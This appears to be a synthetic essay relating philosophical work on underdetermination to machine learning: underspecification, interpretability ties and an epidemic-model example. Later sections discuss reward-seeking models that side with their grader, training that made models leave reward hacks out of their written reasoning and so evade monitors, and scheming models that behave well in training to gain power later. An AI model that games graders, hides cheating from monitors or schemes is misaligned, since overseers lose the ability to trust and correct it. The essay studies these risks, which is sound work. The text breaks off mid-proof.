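# Critiques of Underdetermination and Whether They Transfer to Machine Learning

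## What underdetermination means in science and in machine learning

In the philosophy of science, underdetermination is the problem that the available evidence does not settle which of several rival theories or models to accept. The French physicist and historian Pierre Duhem gave the classic account of it early in the twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it from physics to knowledge in general. Philosophers still disagree about how much it matters. Some think it rules out believing any scientific claim about things nobody can observe, while others think it is mostly a shortage of data that later research will fix. Machine-learning researchers have since described a similar problem, in which many different models fit the same data equally well.

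The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the basic idea with a shopping bill. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The prices and the total rule out six oranges, which would cost $12, but one orange and eight apples would fit, and so would two oranges and six apples. The bill gives only one equation, a + 2o = 10, for two unknowns. Scientific evidence can also fit more than one explanation. Suppose children who play violent video games are also more aggressive in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or bullying may lead to both. The correlation alone is compatible with each of these explanations.

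### Holist and contrastive, transient and permanent

Philosophers use "underdetermination" for two different problems. One, holist underdetermination, concerns which belief to give up after a prediction fails. No theory yields a prediction by itself. To predict the path of Uranus, an astronomer needs Newton's laws and further assumptions, called auxiliary assumptions, about which bodies pull on the planet. If the prediction fails, it follows only that at least one of the laws or auxiliary assumptions is false.

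Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and gave up the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. In 1859 Leverrier tried the same approach with an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, proposing a small planet called Vulcan. Tulodziecki (2025) recounts in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* that people reported sightings of Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for the orbit without an extra planet. Astronomers could not have told from the failed predictions alone that the assumed number of planets was wrong in the first case and Newton's laws were wrong in the second.

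Contrastive underdetermination concerns which of several rival theories the evidence supports, and it can arise even when no prediction has failed. The usual analogy is curve-fitting. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and although each new point eliminates infinitely many of them, infinitely many remain. John Stuart Mill made the same point about hypotheses in the nineteenth century, adding that our minds are "unfitted to conceive" most of the possible rivals. Answering the holist question would not help, because a physicist who knew which assumption to blame for a failed prediction would still not know how many other theories fit the data.

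Both forms can be transient or permanent. Underdetermination is transient when current evidence does not settle which rival theory is right but further evidence could. The particle and wave theories of light were one example, and Tulodziecki credits the white-spot experiment, which revealed a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, with settling the matter. Underdetermination is permanent when no possible evidence could settle it. Wolf and Read (2025), in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, use "permanent" more narrowly, for theories whose predictions differ but can come arbitrarily close, and apply "strong" to theories whose predictions match exactly. In the broader sense both cases are permanent, since observation could not settle either.

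Tulodziecki doubts that the distinction between transient and permanent underdetermination is very useful. Whenever new evidence goes against a theory, its defenders can change the auxiliary assumptions until the theory fits again, so a transient tie can turn into an endless series of transient ties. This seems right as a point of logic, but it applies equally to the shopping bill, since someone who has counted the oranges may have miscounted. Duhem recognized that defenders of the particle theory could always have rebuilt their optics, but he denied that doing so would always be reasonable. The distinction seems useful enough as long as people change an auxiliary assumption only when they have some reason besides wanting to rescue the theory.

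### The argument from empirical equivalence

The most ambitious use of underdetermination starts from the permanent, contrastive kind. Two theories are empirically equivalent if they have exactly the same observable consequences. The argument then runs:

1. Every theory has empirically equivalent rivals.
2. All possible evidence supports empirically equivalent theories equally.
3. So no theory deserves belief over its rivals.

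The rivals have to contradict the original theory. Otherwise they might be the same theory in different words, and nobody would need to choose between them. Bas van Fraassen's well-known example comes from Newton's physics. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest, but he realised that every observable prediction would stay the same if it were drifting in some direction at a constant speed. Any speed and any direction will do, so there are infinitely many rivals.

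One example does not show that every theory has such rivals. The general claim relies on holism, the view that predictions always depend on auxiliary assumptions. If holism is right, a theory that makes the wrong predictions can, in principle, be paired with different assumptions that yield the right ones. The claim about equal support needs a separate defence. It follows if only the truth or falsity of a theory's own observable consequences can count for or against it, because equivalent theories share all of those consequences.

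The conclusion follows from the two premises, so critics have to reject at least one. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin rejected both in 1991. Kyle Stanford agrees that nobody has shown that all theories have empirically equivalent rivals, but he thinks that rivals nobody has yet conceived pose a serious threat even if they aren't equivalent.

The argument challenges belief in a theory's claims about what people cannot observe. It does not imply that Newton's mechanics gives bad predictions, and someone who accepted every step of the argument could still use Newton's mechanics to build bridges. Van Fraassen's own view, constructive empiricism, is that science aims only at theories that are correct about what people can observe, and an empirically equivalent rival does not threaten that aim. How much the argument matters therefore depends largely on whether people want to believe a theory or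 model or just use it, and in machine learning they often just want to use it.

### Underspecification

In machine learning, a training run adjusts the numerical parameters of a function until its outputs match a set of examples. Developers call the resulting function a predictor and usually test it on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that were not used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors that score about equally well on this test. If the procedure selects predictors only by these scores, arbitrary details determine which one it returns. One such detail is the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. The paper compares the situation to a system of linear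 equations with more unknowns than independent equations, like the shopping bill.

A trained model's failure is due to underspecification only if a predictor without the fault would have scored just as well, so that the training run had no basis for selecting it. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that failed for a different reason. It relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because those marks carried real information about the diagnosis, the best possible score on the training distribution required using them, and retraining with a new seed would not fix the problem.

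Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, traces the problem to Duhem and Quine. Some neural networks are flexible enough to approximate practically any function, so their parameters can be set to fit the data together with any further prediction one chooses to add. Training a network means fitting a function to finitely many data points, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's warning about the curve-fitting analogy applies much less to machine learning than to science. The encyclopedia warns against drawing conclusions about science from that analogy because scientists testing fundamental hypotheses are rarely fitting curves.

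Still, predictors that score equally on held-out data are not usually empirically equivalent, because running them on other inputs can reveal different outputs. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences among image classifiers trained identically except for the random seed. Differences between runs also complicate published comparisons in medical imaging. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) notes that two runs of the same model can differ significantly, and estimates how much more evidence researchers then need to call one model better than another.

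The underdetermination described so far concerns which of the functions that fit the training data a training run will return. These functions are tools, and two spam filters with different parameters need not make conflicting claims about the world. A developer who cannot choose between them can average their outputs, whereas averaging cannot settle a scientific question such as whether the universe is at rest. Developers can still be right or wrong about whether a given filter will work on next year's email, but that is a claim about the predictor.

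A different kind of underdetermination arises when investigators must decide what to believe about why a trained model behaves as it does. Suppose a chatbot refuses certain requests. One investigator thinks it is responding to the topic, another thinks a single keyword triggers the refusal, and both accounts fit every transcript collected so far. These are rival claims about a matter of fact, and at most one can be the complete explanation. The investigators are doing ordinary science, except that people made the object they are studying. They might test the two accounts by sending the chatbot a request on the same topic without the keyword.

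Researchers who work on such explanations have noticed the connection with philosophy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) cites contrastive underdetermination in asking whether the inner workings of a neural network have a unique explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats underdetermination as a structural feature of reasoning from finite evidence. It recommends working out the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence, then asking what further evidence could separate them. This advice assumes that further evidence could separate them, which is true only if the underdetermination is transient rather than permanent.

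### A worked example: the early epidemic

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a simulated epidemic, simple enough to check by hand. They use a standard model that divides a population of size N into susceptible people (S), infected people (I) and recovered people. Two parameters govern it: β, the transmission rate per day, and D, the number of days for which an infected person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

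dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D.

The first term is new infections and the second is recoveries. D'Amour and colleagues generated the data from this model, so the model is known to be correct. The only task is to recover β and D from early case counts and forecast the rest.

Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and the early counts determine only that difference. As with the shopping bill, there is one equation and two unknowns. For example, β = 0.35 with D = 10 gives 0.35 − 0.1, and β = 0.75 with D = 2 gives 0.75 − 0.5. Both equal 0.25 a day, so cases double a little faster than every three days.

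The peaks are another matter. Let R = βD, the number of people whom one case infects when everyone else is susceptible. With S and I written as shares of the population, dividing the equation for I by the equation for S gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(RS). It follows that I + S − (ln S)/R stays constant throughout the epidemic, and it starts at about 1. Infections stop growing when S has fallen to 1/R. Putting that value in gives the largest share of the population infected at once, a standard result that Pereira (2025), in *Epidemics models in Networks*, also derives:

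peak = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth (per day) | R | Peak share infected at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 10 | 0.25 | 3.5 | about 36% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | about 6% |

In a city of a million people, that is the difference between roughly 356,000 and 63,000 people infected at the same time. D'Amour and colleagues show two forecasts whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude. In their simulation, the forecast depended on the value of D where the fitting procedure happened to start.

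The example doesn't clearly separate the two machine-learning questions. Each pair of values is a predictor that a training run might return, but it is also a hypothesis about the disease, since people either stay infectious for ten days or they don't. The parameters of a large neural network seldom have such a plain meaning.

Later case counts would distinguish the two pairs of parameter values. Once a tenth of the population is no longer susceptible, growth falls to 0.215 a day for the first pair and 0.175 for the second. Okolie (2026), in *Bayesian Inference in Epidemic Modelling*, fitted the same kind of model to 60 days of noisy simulated counts, which included the peak, and recovered both parameters almost exactly. The underdetermination is therefore transient, but a hospital that has to order beds in the second week must do so before the later counts are available.

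Evidence other than case counts can settle the values of D and β sooner. D'Amour and colleagues mention studies of how long patients carry the virus, which constrain D, and surveys of how often people meet, which constrain β. Pereira works through a 1978 influenza outbreak at an English boarding school with 763 boys. The number of sick boys tripled from 25 to 75 in a day, which fixes β − 1/D at about 1.1. The boys stayed infectious for about two days, and with D = 2 the formula gives a peak of about 247. But they were *ill* for five days on average, and mistakenly setting D = 5 would give the same early growth and a predicted peak of about 426, compared with an actual peak of 296.

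## Laudan and Leplin's two arguments, tested on trained models

Laudan and Leplin (1991), in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*, attacked both premises of the argument from empirical equivalence: that every theory has empirically equivalent rivals, and that evidence supports the theory and those rivals equally.

Their case against the first premise starts from three claims that most philosophers of science already accepted. What people can observe changes, as it did when microscopes made bacteria visible. Theories yield predictions only with auxiliary assumptions. Scientists also keep revising and adding to those assumptions. So nobody can draw up a final list of a theory's observable consequences, and two theories that share all of them today may differ once somebody builds a new instrument or learns a new fact to combine with them. In the epidemic example, clinical evidence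 about how long patients stay infectious is such a fact. Laudan and Leplin concluded that theories are equivalent only relative to a state of knowledge. Defenders of the first premise had also relied on changeable auxiliary assumptions.

In *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) compare standard particle physics with a theory that adds an undetectable dragon in somebody's garage. No observation separates the two theories until someone invents a dragon detector a century later. Newton's drifting universe is a similar case. Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics requires absolute velocity, so physicists who came to accept it might again have grounds for taking absolute motion seriously. Frost-Arnold and Magnus read Laudan and Leplin as implying that there could never be empirically equivalent theories. But the three claims show only that new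 knowledge could overturn any finding of equivalence, and it might never do so.

Some neural networks can't be distinguished by any future test of their outputs. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the network computing the same function, so the outputs match on every input. But the two versions hardly count as rivals. Norton (2003) argues in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* that if someone can prove two theories equivalent within a journal article, the theories are similar enough in structure that they may just be one theory in two formulations. The two versions of the network fit that description well.

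### Whole systems, new rivals and constructed ones

Samir Okasha replied in 1997 that Laudan and Leplin should have compared whole systems of belief rather than single theories. The consequences of a single theory change with its auxiliary assumptions, but a whole system already includes those assumptions. Two whole systems could therefore be equivalent regardless of what scientists later add. This reply addresses the argument about auxiliary assumptions but not the one about new instruments, and it leaves open whether every system has an equivalent rival.

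Underdetermination also doesn't require the same rival to last, because a new equivalent rival may replace each one that new knowledge eliminates, much as in the endless series of transient ties that Tulodziecki described. Laudan and Leplin's argument doesn't rule this out. But anyone who makes this objection still has to show that there will always be another rival.

André Kukla offered a method for constructing empirically equivalent rivals to any theory T. One rival says that everything observable happens as if T were true, but T is false. Another says that the world obeys T whenever somebody is observing it and follows other laws the rest of the time. The method works for whole systems as well as single theories, and at any date. Kyle Stanford replies that such rivals only repeat Descartes' worry about an all-powerful deceiver, and give a physicist no more reason to doubt T than anyone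 has to doubt that there are trees. John Earman was less reassured by the shortage of serious examples. He thought a few real ones were enough to make us suspect that people lack the imagination to find the rest.

Stanford's answer seems right about physics, but it doesn't carry over to trained models. "It behaves as intended when observed, and differently otherwise" is a serious hypothesis about a language model. Training reinforces only graded outputs, so a model that can detect grading could learn to behave well only when it is graded. An ordinary training run might therefore produce what Kukla's recipe describes.

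### Giving a model a new belief

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested a hypothesis close to this one. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scores well. The trained model may pursue what its developers intend, or it may pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically, and more tests under the same conditions won't tell them apart. Telling them apart requires a further assumption, that the model believes the grader rewards one thing and the developers want another.

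Researchers can make that assumption true. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be unreliable, because the model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained copies of the model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers describing what each party prefers. Their first version described only one party's preference, and it failed because models shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, one model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents describing a coding style favored by EU law, and it inferred that the leadership would want that style too.

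So they set two parties against each other, and gave a second copy of the model the same conflict with the preferences swapped. In one experiment the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The two hypotheses now make opposite predictions:

| Belief given to the model | A reward-seeker | A model that follows its developers |
|---|---|---|
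| Grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | breaks the promise | keeps the promise |
| Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | keeps the promise | breaks the promise |

The measure is the rate of promise-breaking in the first row minus the rate in the second. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time in the first condition and 9% in the second, a gap of 78 points. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points.

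The trend also appeared in 14 coding evaluations, where the conflict was over neutral choices such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little over the run. Without this comparison, the trend might be explained by later versions simply absorbing the documents better.

Duhem's point applies to this experiment too. It assumes that the extra training changed the intended belief and nothing else that matters. That wasn't quite true, because both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because reading so much about honesty made honesty more salient. Subtracting one condition's result from the other's should remove this shared effect. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the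 grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on short Python tasks it identified the right party each time. They can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the documents that favors one party, but these auxiliary assumptions do have independent support.

The result supports Laudan and Leplin and extends their argument, because these investigators created a helpful auxiliary assumption by altering what they were studying, while astronomers have to wait for one to turn up. The result also supports the reply about successive rivals. A reward-seeker might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish the two, because both kinds of model follow the grader while oversight is present.

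### Looking inside the network

Laudan and Leplin's point about new instruments looks even more promising for machine learning, because a developer can record every number inside a network while it runs and change any of them. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

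Internal measurements have already distinguished between hypotheses that transcripts could not. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which investigators found that the model represented environments that were easy to cheat in differently from other environments. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. A transcript that never mentions grading could not have revealed either finding.

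Complete access doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, though. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports experiments on networks so small that Méloux and colleagues could check every candidate explanation of a given kind. The networks had learned simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true, check whether only the second is true, and accept either case. These procedures always give the same answer but take different intermediate steps.

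Researchers commonly look for such explanations in two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tested both. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behavior by itself, and then interpret what its neurons compute. They found many circuits that reproduced the behavior without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The second is to start with a candidate procedure and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. To test a match, researchers change a step in the procedure, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate procedures for XOR and found perfect matches for both in the same network, each in several places.

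New instruments would not help here, since the investigators already knew every weight. They lacked a criterion strict enough to exclude all the candidates but one. The paper discusses stricter criteria, as well as accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the network. Accepting any such explanation means giving up on the question of which procedure the network really uses, though for some networks that question may have no single answer. It is hard to know how far the result extends to large models, where nobody can enumerate the candidates. But it shows that candidates can remain tied even when there is nothing left to observe, which Laudan and Leplin's first argument doesn't allow for.

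### When training spoils the evidence

In Laudan and Leplin's argument, changes in auxiliary assumptions break ties between theories, but such changes can also create ties. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who monitor this text usually assume that a model taking an improper shortcut will mention it. Under that assumption, the hypotheses "the model is doing the task properly" and "the model is cheating" predict different text.

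Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how this assumption can fail. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty reached the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was responsible.

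A monitor's finding no mention of a hack was much weaker evidence of good behavior at the end of training than at the start. If the model never mentions a hack when there isn't one, then by Bayes' rule, finding no mention divides the odds of a hack by 1/0.112, or about nine, at the start of training, but by only 1/0.364, or a little under three, at the end.

In optics, light behaves the same way whichever theory physicists prefer, but developers may train a model on the same evidence they use to judge it. What they can observe may also shrink without any such penalty. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Both are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but together the results led OpenAI to expect that monitoring through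 written reasoning will become harder as models become more intelligent.

### Same predictions, different support

Laudan and Leplin's second argument would matter even if every theory had equivalent rivals. They argued that theories with the same observable consequences can differ in how well they are supported, because a result can support a hypothesis that doesn't entail it, and not every result that a hypothesis entails supports it.

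Their example of the first comes from geology. The theory of continental drift entails that regions of the Earth used to have different climates, and that the magnetism of old rocks will be out of line with that of recent rocks in the same region. Finding this misalignment supports the theory, and through it the claim about climate, although that claim by itself entails nothing about magnetized rock.

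Suppose, for illustration, that drift starts with a probability of 20%, and that the climate claim is certain if drift is true and 50% likely if it isn't. The climate claim then has a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the magnetism raises the probability of drift to 80%, and bears on climate only through drift, the probability of the climate claim rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. A hypothesis with the same observable consequences as the climate claim but no connection to drift would get none of this support.

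To show the converse, they imagined someone who claims that reading scripture induces puberty. This person's evidence is a study of boys in Lynchburg, Virginia, who read scripture regularly from the age of seven and had all reached puberty by sixteen. The hypothesis entails this result, but the result doesn't support it, because the boys would have reached puberty anyway. Laudan and Leplin thought philosophers had confused what a hypothesis logically entails with what gives people reason to believe it.

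This argument has held up better than the first. Norton notes that on most accounts of inductive reasoning, shared consequences can support two theories to different degrees. Worrall (2009) makes a related point in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*. Duhem showed that people can always construct a rival theory that merely fits the same data, but Worrall sees no reason to think the data support the rival equally well.

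The geological example needs some care. Carl Hempel pointed out in 1945 that if a result supported every theory that entails it, and support for a theory always passed to everything the theory entails, then any result would support any claim. For example, the magnetism of some rocks would support the combined claim that the rocks are magnetized and the Moon is made of cheese, and so would support the claim about the Moon. Continental drift is different because it gives the climate and the magnetism a common cause. Okasha's move to whole systems of belief is harder to answer. If a system includes continental drift, magnetized rock is one of the system's own consequences, and no outside evidence remains to favor that system over an equivalent one. The scripture example still stands, because the hypothesis in it entails the result.

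Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, accept Laudan and Leplin's reasoning but think it shows only that science has tools that may eventually break a tie, not that the problem has been refuted. They apply the reasoning to Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity, which make the same observable predictions about slowing clocks and shrinking rods. Einstein's theory later gained indirect support of the geological kind, because general relativity builds on its account of space and time and explained Mercury's orbit. But nobody could have known in 1905 that this support would come. Their cautious conclusion therefore seems right, though it offers little help to a developer who has to release a model next month.

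Developers who choose models by held-out score alone make the mistake that Laudan and Leplin diagnosed only if they treat the score as enough to show what the predictor has learned. A high score is good evidence that a predictor will do about as well on further examples from the same source, and for that purpose two predictors with equal scores have roughly equal support. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. A classifier that detects pneumonia should score well on X-rays from the same hospitals, but one that recognizes the hospital may score just as well, so the result was to be expected either way, as with the boys in Lynchburg.

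Choosing by score alone also ignores indirect evidence. Suppose a team trains ten classifiers by the same procedure, examines nine and finds that eight rely on which hospital an X-ray came from. The team then has good reason to distrust the tenth, even though a claim about the tenth entails nothing about the other nine. The results are connected by a more general hypothesis, that the procedure tends to produce classifiers that rely on the hospital. Continental drift plays the same role in Laudan and Leplin's example. Even if the tenth classifier has the best held-out score, the team has reason to test it on X-rays from a new hospital before using it there.

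## What more data, better priors and new experiments can settle

When several models fit a set of hospital X-rays equally well, X-rays from a new hospital could show which is better, even if another million from the old hospitals would not. In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) sorts the causes of such ties partly by whether more data would remove them. Statistical causes are small samples and noisy measurements, and their effects fade as the sample grows. Structural causes are part of the problem itself, such as an important variable that nobody has measured, and they persist however much more data of the same kind is collected. Procedural causes are choices about training, such as where to start and when to stop, which developers could in principle make differently.

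### More data

More data settled the epidemic example, but other cases can require much more of it. The usual bound on the gap between a model's error on a sample and its true error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. If the difference between two models' true error rates is a tenth as large, telling them apart therefore takes roughly a hundred times as much data.

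Parikh's example of two measurements with a correlation of about 0.99 shows how a statistical tie can approach a structural one. A model that relies mostly on the first measurement can make almost the same errors as one that relies mostly on the second. In ordinary regression, a correlation of ρ between two measurements multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient by 1/(1 − ρ²), which here is about 50. An analyst would therefore need about fifty times as many cases to estimate the coefficients as precisely as if the measurements were uncorrelated. If the two measurements always agreed exactly, no sample would be large enough to estimate their separate coefficients.

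Image classifiers are a harder case. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also took BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times from different starting values. They tested every copy on ordinary photographs and on heavily corrupted versions of them. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses.

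| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The copies scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs, but the spread among the ResNets was more than twenty times as large on pixelated ones. With 50,000 test images, chance in the choice of images would account for only about 0.2 points of that spread. Picking the copy that scored best on ordinary photographs wouldn't help much, because those scores correlated only weakly with scores on corrupted images.

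Sensitivity to the seed seems to have a structural cause, although Parikh counts it as procedural. A new seed only produces a different model from the tied set, and the models tie because ordinary photographs contain too little information about how to handle pixelated ones. BiT's extra data raised average accuracy on every test but did not reliably shrink the spread between copies, which fell for pixelated images and more than doubled for altered contrast. The BiT figures may understate the problem, since all 30 copies shared their earlier training.

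Retraining one of today's largest models dozens of times would be extremely expensive, so the recent evidence comes from smaller language models, and it is mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and found that training mostly went the same way, with a few outliers. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (2026), Zhong let a chatbot with about two billion parameters choose the reward for its own answers during reinforcement learning, and repeated the training 60 times. Every run produced a different persona, including one that professed love for the universe and another that was loyal to the Party. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a self-chosen reward constrains a model far less than predicting billions of words does. Neither result shows whether runs differ less in the largest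 models.

### More varied data

Developers can also add different kinds of data, such as X-rays from many hospitals. This variety eliminates narrow shortcuts, but we are less certain what it favors in their place.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) takes up this question for reinforcement learning. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

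A trait can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. Suppose 20% of a model's responses involve reasoning about the grader, and that these earn an average reward of 0.9 while the rest earn 0.6. If each kind of response became more common in proportion to its reward, the share that reason about the grader would rise to 0.18/0.66, or about 27%, in a single step. Biologists use the same arithmetic, called the Price equation, for traits under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small simulation where reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait correlated with quality became more common, and a trait correlated with poor quality became rarer.

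*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests why variety in environments matters. In each environment, the simulated model can earn reward either by thinking about what the grader wants or by using a skill specific to that environment. Practice in one environment partly carries over to others. The model can practice reward-seeking in every environment, so with enough environments, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it was very rare at the start. This result assumes that thinking about reward improves performance on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. That seems right, and it means variety favors general abilities of many kinds.

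Varied training can therefore separate narrow shortcuts from general strategies, but as long as the graders reward good work, reward-seekers will score the same as models that sincerely try to do each task. Which of these two becomes more common then depends on how easily each is learned and how common it was to begin with.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided with its grader more as reinforcement learning went on. But vigji (2026) did not find this effect in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, which used the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models were trained differently, so the results don't contradict each other, but they count against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers.

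### Better priors

When the data are consistent with several hypotheses, people may still have reason to find some more believable than others. Laudan made this point in *Demystifying Underdetermination* in 1990, a year before his paper with Leplin. He argued that it isn't reasonable to believe something merely because the evidence leaves it logically possible.

Laudan attacked Quine's claim that people may hold on to any theory whatever the evidence, which Laudan took to imply that all rival theories are equally believable. Quine had imagined someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street and then finds none. The believer could keep the belief by using "Elm Street" to mean Oak Street, which does have brick houses, or by claiming to have hallucinated. Laudan agreed that people can do such things, but said Quine hadn't shown that they are reasonable. To show that, Quine would have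 had to examine the rules scientists use to choose between theories, and he had examined only the rule of rejecting theories with known counterexamples.

In machine learning, the architecture and the training algorithm also make some functions much more likely to result than others, regardless of what people consider reasonable. Predicting what a training run will produce requires knowing these built-in biases, and a dispute about scheming depends on them.

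A scheming model behaves well in training to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out a counting argument for expecting such models. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well until training ends, while only a few goals would lead to good behavior directly. Carlsmith relies mostly on a loose version of the argument, which holds that because so many goals could lead to scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for models trained by standard methods and capable of it.

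Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose a function gives a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs. If a network is trained on the right answers for half of the combinations, 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training data, and only one of them gets all the other answers right. Counting functions would lead us to expect coin-flip accuracy on the other half, but trained networks often do far better.

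Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied functions of this kind in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. A network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. They found this bias strong enough to offset the much greater number of complex functions. When they chose initial weights that weakened the bias, the networks generalized worse on simple tasks.

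These results are good evidence against giving every function equal weight, which is the mistake Laudan found in Quine. They don't settle whether a large model will scheme, because nobody knows whether the simplest way to score well in its training is an honest one. Carlsmith notes that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training might settle on a very simple one, but that scheming also takes extra reasoning, which training may discourage. His loose version requires a positive reason to dismiss a possibility, without giving all the possibilities equal weight, and a general bias towards simplicity isn't specific enough to be that reason.

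Whether simpler explanations are more likely to be true is also a separate question. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, knows of no serious foundation for thinking they are. He recommends that scientists report the range of predictions from all the hypotheses consistent with the data and with assumptions they can defend, and that policymakers plan for the whole range. This seems sensible for developers too, although the range may be too wide to be very useful.

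### Preferences and mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that favoring simple explanations is not enough to work out what an irrational agent prefers. This problem matters both for learning what people want and for identifying a trained model's goals.

Suppose an observer knows what an agent would do in every possible situation. Call this complete record of its behavior π. The observer wants to know the agent's preferences, but agents make mistakes, so the explanation needs two parts. One is a reward function R, which says how much the agent wants each outcome. The other is a planner p, the possibly flawed procedure by which the agent turns wants into actions. A pair fits the behavior if p(R) = π. The simplest pair is the one that the shortest computer program can specify. The proof then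 runs:

1. Take the true pair, whatever it is. Applying p to R produces π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with a few extra lines.
2. A few more lines turn a program for π into a perfectly rational agent that wants to do exactly what it does. Its reward is 1 for the action π specifies and 0 for any other.
3. A few lines also suffice for an agent that wants nothing and acts as π specifies regardless, and for one that wants the reverse of what it does and always picks the worst option.
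4. Each of these false pairs is therefore at most a fixed length longer than the true one, however complicated the agent is.

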